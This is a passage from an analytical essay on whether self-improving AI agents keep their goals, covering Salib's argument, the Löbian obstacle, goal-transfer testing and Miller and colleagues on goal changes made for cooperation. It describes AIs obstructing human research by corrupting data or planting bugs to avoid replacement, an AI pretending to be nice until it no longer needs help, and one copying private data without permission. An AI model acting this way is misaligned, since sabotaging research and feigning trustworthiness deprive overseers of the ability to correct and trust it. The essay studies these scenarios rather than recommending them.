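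An AI that copies its objective into a successor can still end up competing with that successor. Copying the objective seems to give an AI an advantage over people, and it is possible because the developers wrote down the objective they trained the AI on. But if the objective gives an AI credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective will want credit for its own paperclips. The two will then compete for steel, and the successor will probably win. Salib expects goals that refer to the AI itself to be common, because an AI would learn little from a reward that arrived whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip.

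An AI may also end up wanting something other than what its developers rewarded. Salib describes an AI that was rewarded only for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When its developers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to love bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same objective, the successor might discover casting and come to love that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a disaster. The first AI also couldn't easily copy its love of bending into its successor, because training spreads such goals across billions of numbers that nobody knew how to interpret when Salib was writing in 2024.

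Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on when it becomes able to do so, to recognise the danger, and to make a successor share its goal. Salib argues that recognising the danger is the easiest of these and aligning a successor the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, but only a few can build better AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human capability, "at least if AIs have their way". Progress at Anthropic doesn't test this prediction, because AI systems already do a good deal of the research there but humans supervise them, so it doesn't show what the AIs would choose.

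Even an AI that recognises the danger may do well to go ahead. Suppose an upgrade would multiply what the agent can achieve by *m*, the successor has a chance *q* of keeping the agent's goal, and the agent achieves nothing if the successor has a different goal. On average, upgrading is worthwhile if

*q* × *m* > 1.

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and could make ten times as many after the upgrade (*m* = 10), should accept the upgrade if *q* is above 10%. But *m* depends on the goal. If an agent wants only to prove one theorem and already has a 60% chance of doing so, no upgrade can raise that chance above 100%, so *m* is at most 1.67 and *q* has to exceed 60%. Salib's argument therefore works better for agents with modest goals than for agents with limitless ones.

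It also works less well for an AI that expects to be replaced soon. Salib observes that companies will probably stop running old models once they have better ones, and he treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. But an AI that can't prevent its replacement has little to lose by gambling on a successor that might share its goal.

An agent that keeps accepting such gambles will probably lose its goal eventually. If *m* is 10 and *q* is one half, each upgrade is well worth the risk, but the goal has only a one in 1,024 chance of surviving ten of them.

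### Demanding proof before every change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not take this gamble, because it rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now would serve its current goal better than running the old code and continuing to search.

Such proofs are especially difficult when the successor will itself act on proofs. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, illustrates the problem with a machine that may perform a certain action only after establishing that a certain statement is true. The statement might be that a bridge is safe to open. The machine builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms by the same rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement. The machine has a full description of how the assistant reasons, but it still can't act on the report, because it has no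 proof that whatever follows from those axioms is true. It has to get the assistant's proof and check every line.

The machine can't prove the principle because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The theorem applies to any consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. It implies that such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. When S is 0 = 1, the principle amounts to the claim that the system can't prove 0 = 1, which means that the system is consistent. Gödel had already shown that no such system can prove its own consistency.

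This matters for agents that build similar or better versions of themselves, which then do the same. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this process tiling and the failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. A chess robot has to approve its successor before it knows which moves the successor will consider, so it can't check each proof in advance. A stronger system can often prove a weaker one reliable, so the robot could give its successor weaker axioms. But each later generation would then need weaker axioms still, and an agent that wanted each generation to reason better than the last would not accept that.

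Weaver considers letting the machine act on a proof that a proof exists. This solves the problem with the assistant, but others remain. For example, the machine might show that it can prove a statement for every individual number and still be unable to conclude that the statement holds for all numbers. He therefore replaces truth with a weaker idea. A statement is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. His extended system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it can't conclude in general that assertible statements are true, so the designers would have to let the machine act on assertibility. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system will never prove a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible, but the machine still has to take those axioms on trust.

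Other researchers have tried different ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential statements. It proposes two logics that avoid this. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. Such an agent can accept good evidence about its successor instead of proof, as people do when they hire someone, but it might be wrong.

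The Löbian obstacle is the same for every goal, because Löb's theorem applies to "this plan will make more paperclips" exactly as it applies to "this plan will cure more people". Yudkowsky notes that the designs for tiling agents that existed by early 2017 allowed any goal. These designs were far from practical, because their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, size 5 takes about four billion steps and size 6 takes about eighteen billion billion. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who thinks all AIs will end up caring about everyone has to claim that engineers could make such designs efficient for kind agents but not for paperclip maximizers. Anyone who thinks the obstacle holds back only kind agents would have to claim the opposite, which is no more plausible.

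### Small changes and careless agents

An agent may be able to improve a lot before it needs to solve any of these problems. When Ines buys a better thermometer, she doesn't worry that she will stop wanting to cure cattle. The chess robot could likewise add a book of openings or a faster processor without changing the code that represents its goal.

Salib accepts that an AI would run a fairly low risk if it improved only its hardware. But he points out that it might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He also suspects that a large gain in speed could change an AI's priorities, since a mind running thousands of times faster would struggle to deal with a world that seemed to stand still. Another cautious plan is for the AI to make exact copies of itself, which would at least start with its goal. Salib replies that large groups, such as companies and governments,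 often act in ways that none of their members intended. The AI could reduce this danger by giving each copy one short task and then deleting it.

Safe improvements can also make later ones safer. With better tools for testing software, the robot might be able to check a change to its search algorithm that it could not have checked before. So it may become easier for an agent to preserve its goals as it improves, though nobody has shown how much an agent could improve this way.

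*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* suggests that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but may face limits they can't cross by improving themselves. The essay compares this to repeatedly adding 1, which produces ever larger numbers but never an infinite one. Random changes and natural selection might get agents past such limits, because neither requires the agent to approve the change.

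Still, an agent can avoid passing on a fault without recognising it. A commenter on the essay imagines an agent whose designers have made it certain that 51 is prime, though 51 is 3 × 17. If it built a successor, it would see no need to include this belief, because it would expect any good reasoner to work it out.

Finally, some agents may not care what their successors want. If ninety-nine AIs refuse to build a better one but the hundredth doesn't mind the risk, the world still gets a better AI. Salib thinks AIs might prevent this by revealing their code to one another and agreeing not to proceed, especially if there are only a few of them at first. They would also have to stop people from building better AI, which he suggests they might do by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code. That is a lot to expect of an AI no more capable than a person. But even if the careless AI goes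 ahead, it may gain nothing, because its successor may use its greater capability for a different goal, such as making thumbtacks.

### Goals that are hard to hand on

The Löbian obstacle is the same for all goals, but agents that rely on tests may find some goals harder to pass on than others. Suppose an agent builds a successor that is wrong about what the agent wants in one case out of a hundred. An agent that wants paperclips can tell with certainty whether something is a paperclip, so 300 test cases give it a 95% chance of discovering the fault.

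Now suppose the agent wants people to flourish, but is wrong one time in ten about whether something is good for someone. A perfect successor would then disagree with the agent in 10% of test cases, and the faulty one in 10.8%. The agent would need about 16,000 cases to tell them apart with similar confidence. Each case might also take much longer, since finding out whether advice has improved someone's life can take years.

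The paperclip maximizer's advantage may be smaller than this suggests. The developers of Salib's metal-bender wrote down an objective about paperclips, but what the AI actually wants isn't written down anywhere. If most AIs learn their goals this way, a simple goal may be nearly as hard to pass on as a complicated one. Tests can also miss a fault that appears only in new surroundings. Opening chests is easy to define and count, but no number of tests with more chests than keys would have revealed that the AI valued keys.

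If some goals are harder to pass on to a successor, that counts against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, as Yudkowsky accepts. His example is a special difficulty in finding a successor that arises for every goal except being nice to all sapient life. The Löbian obstacle is not such a difficulty, because kind agents face it too. The thousands of extra tests would be one, because they are necessary for human flourishing but not for paperclips. How much they matter depends on how much efficiency the agent loses by running them, since Yudkowsky would be satisfied with an agent 95% as efficient as its rivals.

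In his example, kindness is the only goal that is easy to pass on, but in reality this advantage may belong to less attractive goals. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals can remain stable in powerful agents. An agent that retrains parts of itself has to supervise the retraining, and it may be able to do this properly only for goals that depend directly on its sense data, such as receiving a reward signal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a very capable agent, already has a similar limit. It can pursue rewards, but there is no easy way to give it a goal about how many diamonds exist. Yudkowsky can reply that his thesis requires only that some possible design can pursue each goal. But that would be little reassurance if every design people had the resources to run resembled AIXI-tl.

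### Routes that an agent refuses to take

An agent that will not deceive or harm anyone has fewer ways to gain capability. All else equal, its fastest option can't be faster than that of an agent without scruples, but it may be just as fast. If the quickest way to a better algorithm is to read the published research, refusing to steal doesn't slow the agent down.

Suppose the refusal does slow an AI down. Two AIs start with the same capability. One copies private data without permission, and its first doubling takes a year. The other asks for permission and waits for answers, so each of its doublings takes 25% longer. The results depend on the returns parameter *r*, which determines whether self-improvement speeds up. The table uses the same growth model as before, with β at 1, and compares a lasting slowdown with a single delay.

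| r | Honest AI if every doubling takes 25% longer | Honest AI if it loses only one year at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls gradually towards 48% of its rival's capability | Almost catches up with its rival |
| 1 | Loses half of its relative capability every five years | Stays at half its rival's capability |
| 1.2 | Growth runs away after 9.7 years instead of 7.7 | Growth runs away one year later |

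If *r* is 1, the handicap compounds, and after twenty years the honest AI is a sixteenth as capable as its rival. If *r* is 0.7, the honest AI always takes 25% longer to reach a given level, but its rival's growth slows enough that the percentage gap between them doesn't widen. If *r* is 1.2, even a two-year delay could let the rival become so much more capable that it never has to compete again.

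A hard ceiling on capability can remove the difference. If neither AI can exceed about a thousand times its original capability and *r* is 1, the dishonest AI reaches that limit in ten years and the honest one in twelve and a half. After that they are equally capable, unless the dishonest AI has used its lead to block the other. The handicap also disappears if the honest AI finds a permitted method that works as well as copying private data, or if it has no rivals and plenty of time.

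Agents without morals also have reasons to avoid some routes to greater capability. An agent that wants to preserve a forest will not fuel its computers with the trees. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy world, the agent burned the bits in a region it didn't care about, and it would have had more to lose if it had cared about that region too. A paperclip maximizer can melt down almost anything except paperclips without losing something it values. A moral agent usually cares about many more things, including people and animals everywhere, so more of the available routes are likely to damage something it values.

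### Help and resistance from others

Honesty may give an AI options that its dishonest rival lacks, which the comparison so far leaves out. Other people might let the honest AI use their data and refuse to give the dishonest one anything. If cooperation makes the honest AI's research 40% more productive, and its scruples slow the work to 80% of its rival's pace, it works at 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 times the rival's pace. It works faster than its rival whenever cooperation raises its productivity by more than 25%. Help may also determine whether self-improvement accelerates, as it did for the two laboratories that passed the threshold of 1 only because each benefited from the other's improvements.

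In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that the prospect of help from others can give an agent a reason to change its final goal. In one example, an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, and if she foresees this, she won't treat it well. Suppose that, judged by the AI's original goal, her help would be worth 100 and rewarding her would lose it 20. If the AI could visibly change itself to hate breaking promises, it would get her help and gain 80 overall.

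An AI that already hates breaking promises doesn't have to change anything. A reputation for honesty can serve the same purpose, but Miller and colleagues point out that it may not be enough when the short-term gain from cheating is large. They expect an AI to change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly see what it wants.

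They illustrate this with a story about a paperclip maximizer that worries its programmers will switch it off. To win their trust, it changes its goal so that their wishes count as much as paperclips. Later it adds the wishes of the rest of humanity, and paperclips then make up only a third of its goal. It can still become more capable, but it has given up most of its original goal to keep that possibility.

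Such changes can leave an agent with a goal it would never have accepted at the start. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standards, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximizer now works to eliminate paperclips, even though it accepted each change willingly. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that was bad by its original goal, but the thumbtack maximizer might then have trusted it less.

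Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it doesn't know which it faces, it will only raid the surrounding fields. An AI that could never lie would announce that its castle was strong if it was, so silence would reveal that it was weak. If the AI loses 100 when its castle is destroyed, the honest AI loses 50 on average. An AI that everyone knows might lie can't convince the attacker that its castle is strong, so it always suffers a raid. It does better than the honest AI if it loses 30 in a raid, but worse if it loses 60.

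Bargaining can also reward unpleasant goals, as with the farmer who threatened to burst the dam. If two agents must agree on how to divide $100, and one would hate to accept less than $80, the other may settle for $20. But if both insist on $80, neither gets anything.

A goal attracts help when others share it or can live with it, whether or not it is good. An AI that wanted to close every factory farm might have excellent moral reasons and still face determined resistance from farmers. An AI that wanted to make its owner rich could find willing partners among people who expected a share.

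### Whether moral agents pay more

A moral agent has one advantage that doesn't depend on what others think of it. If it wants people to be healthy and doesn't mind who cures them, it can make a thousand copies of itself without creating competitors, unlike Salib's agent that wants credit for its own paperclips. A moral agent should also find it easier to work with other moral agents, since they want many of the same things. But any agent with impartial goals can have this advantage. An agent that wants paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, can trust its copies just as well.

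Trust is a less secure advantage, because an untrustworthy agent may be able to imitate a trustworthy one. One strategy Yudkowsky lists for a paperclip maximizer is to pretend to be nice for a while. If the pretence is perfect and puts the agent at no disadvantage, the agent will get as much help as a trustworthy one. The pretence is more likely to fail if others can inspect the agent's code, or watch what it does when it could gain by cheating. In the story about the nervous paperclip maximizer, the AI makes its code easier to read for this reason.

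Moral agents may also have more to fear from an upgrade. A paperclip maximizer that accidentally creates a thumbtack maximizer ends up with no paperclips, but it doesn't care what else the successor does. A moral agent cares about everyone the successor might hurt. If a bad outcome counts as a loss *L*, the test for an upgrade that would multiply its achievements by ten becomes

10*q* − (1 − *q*) × *L* > 1.

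When *L* is zero, the agent should upgrade if its successor has more than a 10% chance of sharing its goal. When *L* is 10, that chance must be more than 55%. A moral agent may therefore wait for better tests while a less scrupulous rival upgrades. The rival will often lose its goal, but if there are many rivals, some may keep theirs by luck.

The balance also depends on how much an agent needs others. Miller and colleagues consider an AI that is by far the most powerful agent and has no reason to adjust its goal to please anyone. Its scruples can still rule out some ways of gaining capability, but it gains nothing from being trusted. Being trustworthy is worth much more when several agents are strong enough to help or harm one another. A moral agent's best chance of benefiting from its morals may therefore come early, while everyone still needs partners. An agent that was only pretending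 to be moral could accept the same help and stop pretending once it no longer needed any.

Extreme competition may be bad for moral and immoral agents alike. Miller and colleagues consider many AIs with the same technology, none of which can survive if it is even slightly less competitive than its neighbours. Each can win more cooperation by caring more about being a good ally and less about its original goals. If they can't agree to limit this shift, they all end up caring almost entirely about being good allies. That needn't include any concern for those who are too weak to be useful, so it can differ from morality even though it may sound similar. The AIs might agree to keep some of their original goals, and such an agreement would be easier to enforce if they could see one another's code.

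An agreement would not help against an agent that wanted only to expand. Such an agent would always use up most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. Most other agents, moral or not, would rather slow down, because they want the resources for something else. A paperclip maximizer could copy the expanding agent's strategy only by using up the material for its paperclips, so it would be at the same disadvantage in this race as a moral agent.
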